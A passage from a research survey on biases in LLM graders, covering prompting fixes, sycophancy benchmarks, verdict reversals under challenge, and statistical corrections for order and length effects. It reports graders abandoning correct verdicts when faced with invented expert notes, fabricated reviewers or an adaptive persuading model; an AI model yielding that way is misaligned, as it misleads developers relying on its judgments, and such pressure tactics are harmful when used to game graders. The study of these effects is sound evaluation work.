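Self-critique names a bias, but it also adds an analysis and a second decision. The standard prompt forbade any explanation. The graders kept their default reasoning settings, but no condition asked them to work step by step without mentioning bias. Huang and colleagues warned about this kind of unequal comparison. The critique that named no bias is a partial control because it also included the extra steps. Its weak result on verbosity suggests that more reasoning alone doesn't explain Claude's gain there, but the study ran this control only on Claude.

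Prompting a grader to reason can produce large gains even when the prompt doesn't mention bias. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of prompting a grader or combining its verdicts, none of which used a bias warning or self-critique. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels under three of the prompts, on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs. The combined method asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores in both answer orders, and declared a tie when the two verdicts disagreed.

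| Grader | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: baseline | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
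| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

On LLMBar, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 13 points. The other four graders gained 4 points or less, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. Claude's gain is close to the largest gain from self-critique in Yin's experiment, which was 15.2 points for Gemma on verbosity.

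The combined method did well on MT-Bench, partly because human annotators sometimes declare ties there too. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Grading both orders and treating disagreement as a tie lowered GPT-4o's result on LLMBar by 11.1 points, even without the other changes. Agreement with labels could also improve without every bias shrinking. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's score for favouring Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but no strategy reduced length bias in all the graders.

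### The outside critic on newer graders

Yang's critic lowered accuracy in five of the nine pairings of a grader with a new bias. It raised accuracy for all three graders on authority, but lowered it for all three on formatting and for two on confidence. Yin and colleagues attribute the drops to the critic's training, which covered only Yang's four original biases, and expect a version trained on the new biases to do better.

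The critic's largest losses came on position bias, which is familiar, so unfamiliar biases can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%, Claude's by 5.4 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 3.8. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite with eight graders from 2024, although their measure also required the verdicts to be correct. One possible reason for the difference is that stronger graders make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the critic's flags are false alarms. A false alarm lowers consistency if it changes the verdict in only one of the two orders.

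The critic did help all three graders on verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment. On verbosity it took gpt-oss-120b to 97.2%, compared with 95.8% for self-critique.

### What a balanced test would need

In all of Yin's tests except the position test, the wrong answer always has the suspect feature, so a grader can use the same shortcut as in Yang's training data. The authority test therefore can't distinguish a grader that has learned to ignore citations from one that has learned to penalize them.

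In the three verdicts that changed from right to wrong with the warning, Claude must have switched from a plain correct answer to a wrong one with a citation, perhaps by chance. This wasn't overcorrection, because the correct answers had no added citations to penalise.

The warnings also described the pattern in the data. The authority warning said that fake citations don't make an answer more correct and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. Llama had made the wrong answers sound scholarly and the right ones sound casual, so the warning gave the grader a useful clue about the test. A developer might get the same clue about real answers from an audit, but real citations are often a sign that someone has checked the facts.

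*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, repeats the common advice to tell graders to penalise unnecessary length. This advice could reward the same shortcut, because a grader that penalised all length would do well on the verbosity set.

A balanced test would put the suspect feature on the right answer in half the pairs. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| | Wrong answer has the citation | Right answer has the citation | Average |
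|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 79% | 97% | 88% |
| Warning that reduces the bias | 91% | 95% | 93% |
| Warning that overcorrects | 91% | 79% | 85% |

Yin's test covers only the first column of figures, where the two warnings look equally good. The second column shows that one warning made the grader worse overall. A test should also include some real, relevant citations to check that the grader still gives them credit.

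The test would also need the original pairs. Yin's study reports accuracy only after the rewriting, so some of Claude's 106 errors may have come from not knowing the answer rather than from the citation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which measures twelve biases, reports accuracy on the original pairs as well. Rewriting one answer at a time would also help, because Yin's study rewrote both, and some of the right answers lost marks for sounding unsure.

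Parts of such a test already exist. Yang and colleagues reversed the pattern for verbosity and bandwagon bias to check their critic, and the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* includes pairs in which the longer answer is clearly more complete.

### Warnings in tests that count both kinds of change

*Grounded but Not Immune* comes closer to a balanced test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used software tools to decide whether another model had completed a task, then decided again after reading a note that claimed an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore true only when Sonnet's first verdict was wrong. After reading it, Sonnet reversed 18% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones.

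The study tried four ways to reduce the note's influence:

| Method | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the grader's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that overturns a "fail" without specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

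The warning made Sonnet less responsive to the note, whether the note was true or false. If a grader is right on a share *a* of tasks without the note, its accuracy is 0.82*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) with the note and 0.95*a* + 0.12(1 − *a*) with the warning added, so the warning helps only when *a* is above about 58%. A grader that is right on 80% of tasks without the note would score 71.6% with the note alone and 78.4% with the warning added. A grader that starts at 50% would score 56% with the note alone and 53.5% with the warning added. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so a more general warning might have less effect.

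A warning can also make a grader overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4.1 by asking it which party was right in 60 disputes. Each side was presented as the user's in turn, so a fair model would favour the same side both times. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.34 units of log-odds, but when the prompt told it not to, it favoured the other party by 5.94.

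The same paper tested yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender partly reduced the average differences between groups, but increased the average distance between its individual decisions and those it made without the information from 3.85 to 4.64 units. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased the distance to 9.24. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed these changes in individual decisions.

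In an older test, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) told GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model not to favour male authors or the majority gender when choosing references for papers. Here too, the instructions reduced the bias only modestly, and they strengthened the preference for the majority gender when most candidate papers had female authors.

### Showing a grader its own audit

All these warnings describe a bias in general terms. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a grader's verdicts improve after it is given its own audit figures. For example, a grader could be told that it chose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time.

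*Grounded but Not Immune* tested one of the closest substitutes for giving a grader its measured error rates. It turned Sonnet's past runs into advice, a short set of habits such as verifying claims and listing every requirement. The advice cut the share of spoiled verdicts from 18% to 8%, a smaller reduction than the one-line warning produced.

The *Self-Blinding* experiments gave the model more specific information by showing it its own decision on the same case with the biasing details removed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B usually adopted that decision, and their answers moved closer to the blinded ones. In the disputes, however, they were more likely to adopt it when it favoured the user. A developer who already has the blinded decision could use it directly, unless the removed details are sometimes relevant.

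An audit figure would be harder for a grader to use, because a rate measured over many verdicts doesn't show which ones are wrong. A grader told that it favours long answers would have to change some of its close verdicts and leave the rest alone. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest this could be difficult, since models shown their own records still predicted their behaviour poorly. A fair experiment would give some graders their real figures and others invented ones. If both groups changed their verdicts by the same amount, the graders would be reacting to the warning rather than the size of the bias.

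## Can a grader tell a valid correction from mere pressure?

A grader that changes its verdict whenever someone objects will fix its mistakes when the objection is right and abandon good verdicts when the objection is wrong. Its revision rate alone therefore doesn't prove whether it can correct itself. A grader that rarely revises may be keeping its verdicts because the objections are wrong.

*FIGS* (2026) tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. It counts giving in without new evidence as a failure and correcting a wrong answer after a valid challenge as a success. SycEval, an older benchmark, adds changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right into one overall sycophancy rate, so a model that accepts good corrections scores worse.

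Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured the two kinds of change separately for eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and was then challenged with a different answer from another model. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the challenge contained the right one. In one condition, the model instead saw both answers side by side in a new prompt and chose between them, as a grader would.

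| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Harmful if initial accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rebuttal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| Formal rebuttal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |

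The last column assumes that someone challenges every answer. A share *a* of the model's first answers is right. If the model abandons a share *r* of these and corrects a share *w* of its wrong answers, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*w* − *ar*. Accuracy falls when *a* is above *w* / (*w* + *r*). A model that starts with 80% of its answers right would lose 23 percentage points after a full rebuttal and 42 after the bare assertion that the answer should be C.

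Every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of challenge, so the models weren't simply obeying. The gap was widest, at 24.6 points, when they compared the answers side by side. A developer who doubts a verdict may therefore get a better result by presenting both cases to the grader in a new session than by arguing with it. GPT-4o mini was an exception to the general pattern, adopting the other answer in 46.1% of side-by-side comparisons but only 37.6% of conversations with a full rebuttal.

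### Stable verdicts that reverse under challenge

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether graders keep their verdicts once they have given them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, compared 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn instructions. After the first verdict, each grader judged the same pair again under three conditions:

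- Repeat: the grader received the original prompt again. Two of 200 verdicts changed.
- Neutral: a follow-up asked the grader to reconsider without favouring either answer. No verdicts changed.
- Challenge: a follow-up favoured the answer the grader had rejected. 49% of verdicts changed.

Some challenges expressed doubt without adding information, some claimed that outside experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring the other answer. The appeal to experts reversed 74% of verdicts, which implies an average of about 37% for the other two types.

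Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, and 64% of the reversals on these pairs were harmful, meaning that they moved the verdict away from the human choice. Even so, the graders were slightly better than chance at deciding which verdicts to reverse. They had agreed with people on 68% of the first verdicts, so reversing verdicts at random would have made about 68% of the changes harmful. The graders reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. They had some ability to tell a good objection from a bad one, but far too little to make up for the larger number of right verdicts they could reverse. Agreement with people fell from 67% to 48% after the appeals to experts.

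### Reversal without control

In this first test, every challenge favoured the answer the grader had rejected. With only two answers to choose from, a grader that did what the challenger wanted would look the same as one that dropped its verdict whenever anyone objected. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second test in which the favoured answer did not depend on the grader's first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict.

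After the challenge, 19.4% of all verdicts changed, and the share that matched the named answer fell to 49.4%, from 51.3% after the neutral prompt. These figures imply that about 53 of the 116 reversals went towards the named answer and about 63 went away from it, so graders often abandoned a verdict just after someone had supported it. If the graders had followed the named answer as often as in the first test, about 24% of all verdicts would have changed, all towards that answer.

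The second test removes the evidence that a challenger can choose the winner. It also suggests that the 49% figure is less general than it looked, because challenges that opposed the first verdict reversed only about 18% of verdicts this time. There is still evidence that a challenge can change verdicts, since the neutral prompt changed none. The graders may have reacted to the suggestion of doubt or disagreement and paid little attention to which answer the challenge favoured.

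The difference matters for the paper's robustness score, which starts at 1 and subtracts half the share of verdicts that changed and half the net movement towards the named answer. In the first test, 49% of verdicts changed, all towards the named answer, so each reversal counts twice and the score is 0.51. In the second test, the score is 0.903.

The challenges also did less practical damage in the second test. Agreement with people fell from 63.7% to 60.5% after appeals to experts and did not fall after the other challenges. Six of the eight entries in a ranking built from the verdicts changed places in the first test, while the combined ranking of six named models in the second stayed the same, although each type of challenge on its own moved two or three of them.

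### Confidence and new justifications

Accepting revisions only when a grader had low confidence in its first verdict may not protect it. Dutta and Moharir asked the graders to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and every rating was between 70 and 100, including those for verdicts the graders later reversed. Confidence fell in 81% of reversals, and in 95% of those that followed an appeal to experts. To use a fall in confidence as a warning sign, a developer would also need to know how often confidence falls when the verdict stays the same.

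Disagreement between graders was a better warning that a challenge would reverse a verdict. In the first test, challenges reversed 43% of verdicts when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had given the same first verdict, and 75% on the 17 pairs where they had disagreed.

The graders' new justifications overlapped little with their old ones. The average overlap was 0.23, where 1 means full overlap, and in 37% of cases it was below 0.20. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the graders invented reasons after changing their verdicts. That may be true, but a grader that had found a real mistake would also write a new justification, since it would have to argue for the other answer. A justification that names no error in the earlier reasoning would be stronger evidence.

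### An audit report as an appeal to authority

When a developer tells a grader that an independent audit has found it biased, the message is an appeal to authority. If the grader defers to every such claim, a mistaken audit will change its verdicts as readily as a correct one, so the change isn't evidence that the audit was right.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the invented expert review that misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misled three other graders, including Claude Opus 4.7. It overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts on some of the five sets of tasks, although all of the graders could run code or inspect files to check the review's claim. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

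The researchers varied the note to find out which parts of it mattered. In this experiment, Sonnet marked which kinds of error another model had made, and the researchers counted how many more kinds it marked after reading the note. Three properties increased the effect:

- A note that asserted an error was present had much more influence than one that asked Sonnet to check for it.
- A note from a domain expert had the most influence, and one from an earlier LLM grader had the least.
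- "Definitely" had more influence than "likely", and "might" had the least.

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo text of the same length, so authority alone was not enough to move the scores. But a typical audit finding is a confident assertion from an expert source, so it has all three properties that strengthened the note. Asking the grader to check for a bias should put less pressure on it than stating that the bias exists. It is unclear whether this would also lead to better corrections, because the experiment measured how far Sonnet's answers moved, not whether they improved.

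Graders still made harmful reversals when they could check the evidence. A panel of three models compared the graders' work with and without the note, and judged that in 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the grader had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it to agree with the note. The two Claude graders also tended to reverse more verdicts when they investigated for longer. This correlation was weak (about 0.2), and it may arise because harder tasks take longer and leave more room for doubt.

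Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from a better investigation. A grader could also reach the right answer just by deferring to the note, so a helpful reversal was not always a good correction.

An invented audit finding might have a larger or smaller effect than the false note, because it would be about the grader rather than the work being graded. The comparison of real and invented audit figures suggested earlier could measure this effect if a third group of graders received a message of the same length with no finding.

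### Nine graders under increasing pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, covers newer graders and a wider range of tasks. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks from six datasets. The tasks included judging whether a response was safe, whether a text was toxic and whether an AI had written it. Each dataset had one version with two possible verdicts and another scored from 1 to 5, where only a move of at least two points counted as a change.

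The study applied six levels of pressure in conversations of up to ten turns. The table averages the results over all nine graders.

| Level | Challenge | Verdicts changed, average of 14 tasks | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Are you sure about that assessment?" | 22% | 10–45% |
| 2 | An argument for the opposite verdict | 19% | 2–44% |
| 3 | A similar argument, credited to an expert with 15 years' experience | 22% | 4–47% |
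| 4 | Three arguments, credited to independent reviewers who all disagree | 44% | 19–71% |
| 5 | Levels 1 to 4 in random order | 34% | 16–64% |
| 6 | Another model argues back and adapts to the grader's replies | 73% | 62–91% |

Crediting an argument to an expert made little difference here, unlike in Dutta and Moharir's tests. Citing three invented reviewers had a much stronger effect, but it also meant presenting three arguments instead of one. The figures for level 6 count a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded. With a single persuader, about half of the verdicts had changed after ten turns.

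The tasks were deliberately difficult, which raised some of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, levels 1 to 5 changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the difficult items. The adaptive persuader succeeded about 70% of the time on both.

As with GPT-4o, a grader that gave steady verdicts on repeated prompts could still change them under pressure. Trivial changes, such as adding a random string to the prompt or reordering the arguments, altered only 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, the lowest share of any grader. It kept 51% of its verdicts across the six levels of pressure. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least stable under trivial changes, which altered 9% of its verdicts, but it kept 81% under pressure, the most of any grader. GPT-5 kept the fewest under pressure, at 42%.

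Five of the datasets had correct labels, so the study could sort changes into corrective ones, which moved towards the label, and corrupting ones, which moved away from it. Between 56% and 63% of changes were corrupting at levels 1 to 5, and 70% were at level 6. Only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scoring scale and level had a statistically significant majority of corrective changes. The study concludes that none of the nine models was consistently robust or corrective under pressure. It also says that pressure lowered accuracy in the other 57 combinations, but the significance test doesn't show this, because some of them may have had no clear effect in either direction.

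The corrupting share, the proportion of changed verdicts that went from right to wrong, depends on how many verdicts were right to begin with, so it doesn't show how well a grader recognises a valid objection. In an invented example from *Jagged Judges*, a grader gets three of five verdicts right and the persuader reverses all five. The corrupting share is 60% because the initial accuracy was 60%. A grader that began with 70% of its verdicts right and had a corrupting share of 60% would have changed wrong verdicts at about 1.6 times the rate of right ones, though its accuracy would still have fallen.

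To judge whether a grader can recognise a valid correction, a developer needs to know how often it abandons right verdicts and how often it abandons wrong ones. It also helps to know in advance which verdicts are likely to change when challenged. In this study, the best predictor of such changes was how many of the nine graders had agreed on the first verdict (average correlation 0.59, ignoring sign). Tests that repeated the prompt or reordered the arguments were weaker predictors, at 0.42 and 0.37 respectively.

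### A shifted threshold or a lost ability to discriminate

Graders can also accept a wrong answer when no one has challenged them, if the answer comes with a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 graders that handle both images and text. Each grader saw an image, a question and an answer, and rated the answer definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The team changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

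| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques but had no more effect on average than a plain justification. When answers came with any of these explanations, the graders rejected fewer of them, whether right or wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the change.

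Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates two possible causes. Suppose a grader judges how correct each answer seems and accepts those above a threshold. Right answers tend to seem more correct than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If the threshold falls, the grader accepts more answers of both kinds. If right and wrong answers come to seem more alike, the grader becomes worse at telling them apart, and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

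If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected and *R* the share of right answers rejected, then

discrimination *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*) and threshold *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (*z* of 50% is 0, and *z* of 84% is about 1). With the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84, while *d′* goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the measures for each grader and found the same pattern. The average threshold fell clearly for all three kinds of explanation, and the average ability to discriminate did not clearly change.

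Explanations helped GPT-5.6 Luna tell right answers from wrong ones but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whatever the averages, what the explanations said still mattered. Generic text with no content made graders slightly more likely to reject an answer, while an explanation taken from a different question raised the rejection of right answers by 30.7 points. Persuasive arguments also swayed graders somewhat when they knew the right answer. On a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time, these arguments lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

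A shifted threshold is easier to repair, because a developer can require stronger evidence before the grader accepts an answer. Telling the grader to judge conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B, so a developer would need to test the repair on each grader.

The same calculation can show whether a warning helps a grader recognise valid objections or just makes it less likely to change its verdicts. Here *d′* compares how often the grader drops wrong verdicts with how often it drops right ones, and *c*, with its sign reversed, is its threshold for changing a verdict. For Sonnet's reversals after the expert's note in *Grounded but Not Immune*, *d′* was 0.39 and the threshold was 0.72. The one-line warning almost doubled the threshold, to 1.41, but raised *d′* only to 0.47, so Sonnet became hardly any better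 at telling when it should change its verdict.

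## How can a known length, order or author effect be removed from scores?

A developer who knows which feature biases a grader's scores can correct for it without prompting the grader to reconsider them. The developer can change the grader's input, adjust its scores afterwards, or alter the model. Each method assumes something about how the bias behaves, and if that assumption is wrong, the correction can also remove real differences in quality.

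### Grading in both orders

Suppose a grader scores two answers side by side on a ten-point scale and adds half a point to the one it reads first. Without this bonus, answer A would get 7.0 and answer B 6.8. With it, A gets 7.5 and B 6.8 when A comes first, and A gets 7.0 and B 7.3 when B comes first. Averaging each answer's two scores gives 7.25 for A and 7.05 for B, which restores the original gap of 0.2 because each answer received the bonus once.

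Averaging verdicts loses more information. In this example, A wins in one order and B wins in the other, so the pair counts as a tie. Every pair whose real gap is below half a point also counts as a tie.

Real verdicts also vary by chance. The table uses the position bias model from Xu, Zeng and colleagues' study and their estimated order effect of 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B. It assumes that chance affects the verdicts in the two orders independently.

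| Quality gap | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Average of both orders | With no order effect | The two orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 89% | 48% | 68% | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 87% | 93% | 95% | 14% |

(In the top row neither answer is better, so the figures describe either one.)

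Averaging win rates over both orders favours neither position, since equally good answers each win half the time. But it doesn't recover the win rate an unbiased grader would give. An answer that is better by 1 unit would win 73% of the time without the order effect and averages 68% with it, so a leaderboard built on these averages understates the differences between models.

Close pairs often stay undecided. At a gap of 1, the grader picks a different answer in each order about half the time. Repeating both orders many times would eventually reveal the better answer, because it wins 68% of verdicts overall. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, though, repetition wouldn't break the tie.

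We can roughly estimate how common such ties are from the baseline rates in Yang and colleagues' self-preference study, which measure how often a grader chose a given answer in both orders. If the two answers in a pair were equally likely to win, doubling a grader's rate gives the share of pairs with a consistent winner, and the rest are ties. On this assumption, LongCat-Flash-Chat tied 13% of the pairs and Kimi-Dev-72B tied 52%. The other 11 graders that could reliably recognise a much better answer fell in between.

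### Estimating the order effect

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate each grader's order effect and subtract it. If *p* is the probability that grader *k* prefers model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s, their formula is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *s*ₖᵢ − *s*ₖⱼ + *a* × *b*ₖ.

The left side is the log-odds of the verdict. On the right, *s*ₖᵢ and *s*ₖⱼ are the qualities the grader attributes to models *i* and *j*, *b*ₖ is the grader's order effect, and *a* is 1 when model *i*'s answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. This equation is the model behind the table, with a separate order effect for each grader.

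The method can work even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a grader sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and picks the first answer 75% of the time in each comparison. Differences in quality can't explain all three results, because they cancel when the three log-odds are added. The sum is 3*b* = 3.3, so the order effect *b* is 1.1. But if a developer compares a new model with a single baseline and always shows the new model first, the developer can't separate the order effect from a difference in quality.

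Subtracting the order effect also avoids an inconsistency that arises when verdicts are averaged over both orders. Suppose A is 1 unit better than B, and B is 1 unit better than C. With the order effect in the table, A beats B 68% of the time on average, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 84% of the time. But qualities fitted to the two 68% figures would predict that A beats C 82% of the time. The mismatch is small here, but it grows with the order effect.

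A grader without an order effect may still disagree with people, so DIAL then calibrates the result to human preferences. It combines the corrected scores of several graders into a consensus ranking and uses human comparisons to estimate how closely people agree with it. For 20 models, the simplest version requires estimating one number from the human comparisons, while a ranking based on human comparisons alone requires estimating 19.

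Estimating fewer numbers reduces random error, but the graders' consensus may be wrong. Cai and colleagues measure error as extra log loss, a penalty for assigning low probabilities to the choices people made. In their approximation, a ranking of *N* models from *n* human comparisons has an expected error of (*N* − 1) / (2*n*). The consensus version's expected error is 1 / (2*n*) + Δ, where Δ is the part of people's preferences that the consensus can't represent. With 20 models, the consensus version is better if Δ is below 0.045 for 200 human comparisons, or below about 0.003 for 3,200.

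An adaptive version therefore lets the human comparisons change the consensus. It minimises the error on human comparisons plus λ times the error on the graders' verdicts. When λ is 0, the ranking depends only on the human comparisons. When λ is very large, the graders' verdicts determine the consensus and the human comparisons only scale it. The software chooses λ by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

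The team tested DIAL on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 graders, using human preferences from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. In one test, five order-sensitive graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5, saw almost every pair in the same order. A simple pooled ranking became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL's predictions remained stable, even after the team added eight artificial graders that responded only to position.

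On Chatbot Arena, DIAL's ranking agreed well with held-out human preferences even when it used few human labels. A ranking based only on human comparisons needed at least 800 to give usable estimates in every trial. With only 2,000 grader verdicts, adding human labels hardly improved the fixed consensus but did improve the adaptive version. A competing method, AtC, performed nearly as well as DIAL, and slightly better with 3,200 human comparisons.

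DIAL assumes that each grader has one constant order effect, although Shi and colleagues found that position bias varies between tasks. It also can't represent ties. And because it estimates the quality of models, it can correct a leaderboard but can't determine which of two particular answers is better.

### Hiding the author and changing the style

Deleting the author label from the grader's input removes the label's whole effect without anyone having to measure it, provided that the answer doesn't name its author elsewhere. Some labels, such as the date of a medical answer, carry useful information, so a developer first has to decide whether the grader needs the label.

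Deleting a cue works only when it is separate from the answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven kinds of cue. Four were added lines that named the model that wrote the answer, reported other reviewers' opinions, claimed careful revision or described the author's social group. Deleting such a line restores the original answer exactly. The other three were extra words, a change of tone and invented citations. These are part of the answer, so removing them means editing it.

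Writing style can also identify an author. *Beyond the Surface* found that rewriting different models' answers in the same style reduced self-preference. But the rewriting model may fix a mistake or drop a qualification, and the grader then scores content the original author didn't write. Rewriting also hides differences in clarity that readers may care about.

Another option is to change the question the grader answers. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won more of the five comparisons won overall. They reasoned that a familiar style might sway a general impression but would have less influence on a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate. The graders saw each pair in both orders.

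The team tested the method on four graders that had strongly favoured their own answers. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average without making the graders noticeably worse at recognising clearly better answers. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict was less effective and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Most of the improvement came from one grader, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, from about 31 percentage points to 9. The average reduction for the other three must have been only 10% to 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall figure. The paper describes its baseline in two ways, as a direct choice between the answers and as separate scores for each, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the judgement into five parts.

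### Length-controlled win rates

Length is harder to hide than a label, so developers often correct for it after grading. AlpacaEval 2, an automatic leaderboard, has GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. It then uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In simplified form, the regression is

log-odds of a win on prompt *x* = *m* + *c* × (length difference) + *pₓ*.

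Here *m* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *c* is the effect of length, and *pₓ* accounts for differences between prompts. To get the length-controlled win rate, the developer sets the length difference to zero, predicts the chance of a win on each prompt, and averages the results.

Suppose a model's answers are 100 words longer than the baseline's on half the prompts and 300 words longer on the rest. It wins 65% of the comparisons in the first half and 80% in the second, or 72.5% overall. The log-odds of winning are 0.62 and 1.39, so each extra 100 words adds 0.38. Extending this linear trend to a length difference of zero gives log-odds of 0.24, or a win rate of 56%. The example ignores other differences between prompts.

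The 56% is an extrapolation, because this model never wrote an answer as short as the baseline's. The estimate also depends on why some of its answers were so much longer. If it wrote 300 extra words on prompts where it had more useful content to add, *c* includes some of that content's value, and the correction removes that value.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that verdicts alone can't separate the effect of length from that of quality when each answer has its own unknown quality. The regression avoids this by replacing each answer's quality with one term for the model and one for the prompt. The length effect can then be estimated, but whether the simplification is right can't be tested from the verdicts.

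### Local regression for reward models

Length-controlled win rates require several models' answers to the same prompts. Many developers need to correct a reward model, a grader trained to give each answer a single number, which is then used to train another model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction that uses only the rewards and the answers' lengths.

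They assume that a reward is the sum of two parts:

*r*(*x*) = *r\**(*x*) + *b*(length of *x*),

where *r\** is the reward without length bias and *b* is the part due to length. To estimate *b*, they calculate the typical reward *r̂* for answers of each length. The corrected difference between two answers is then

[*r*(*x*₁) − *r*(*x*₂)] − [*r̂*(length of *x*₁) − *r̂*(length of *x*₂)].

Suppose answer A has 1,800 characters and a reward of 2.4, while answer B has 600 characters and a reward of 1.9. If the typical rewards at those lengths are 2.1 and 1.2, subtracting them leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.7, so B wins by 0.4 after the correction.

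The simplest way to calculate *r̂* is to average the rewards of all answers within a certain distance of the given length, but the result depends on the distance chosen. Local regression is less sensitive to this choice. It fits a line through the answers nearest in length, giving more weight to closer ones, then reduces the weight of outliers and fits the line again.

An older approach subtracts a fixed penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. In the example, this takes 1.8 points from A and 0.6 from B, so B wins by 0.7. But reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one model can be far too weak or too strong for another. If another model gave the same answers 24 and 19, the penalty would reduce A's lead only from 5 to 3.8.

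Huang and colleagues tested the corrections on 33 reward models using RewardBench. They also had eight reward models with a strong length bias rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval. To see whether a language model could raise its win rate by writing more, they instructed five of the ranked models to answer normally, in detail or concisely, and measured how much each model's win rate varied with the instruction. The table gives the averages.

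| Correction | Strength of correlation between reward and length (33 models) | Variation in win rate under length instructions (8 models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | not listed |
| Fixed penalty | 0.21 | 21.0% |
| Length-controlled regression | not listed | 13.3% |
| Local average | 0.04 | 10.3% |
| Local regression | 0.02 | 10.1% |
| Fixed penalty, then local regression | 0.02 | 18.1% |

Local regression nearly eliminated the correlation between scores and length. It changed few verdicts for reward models that had little length bias, and no model lost more than about 1 point of accuracy. The method also worked on GPT-4's pairwise verdicts, producing a ranking of models that agreed with human preferences about as well as AlpacaEval 2's did.

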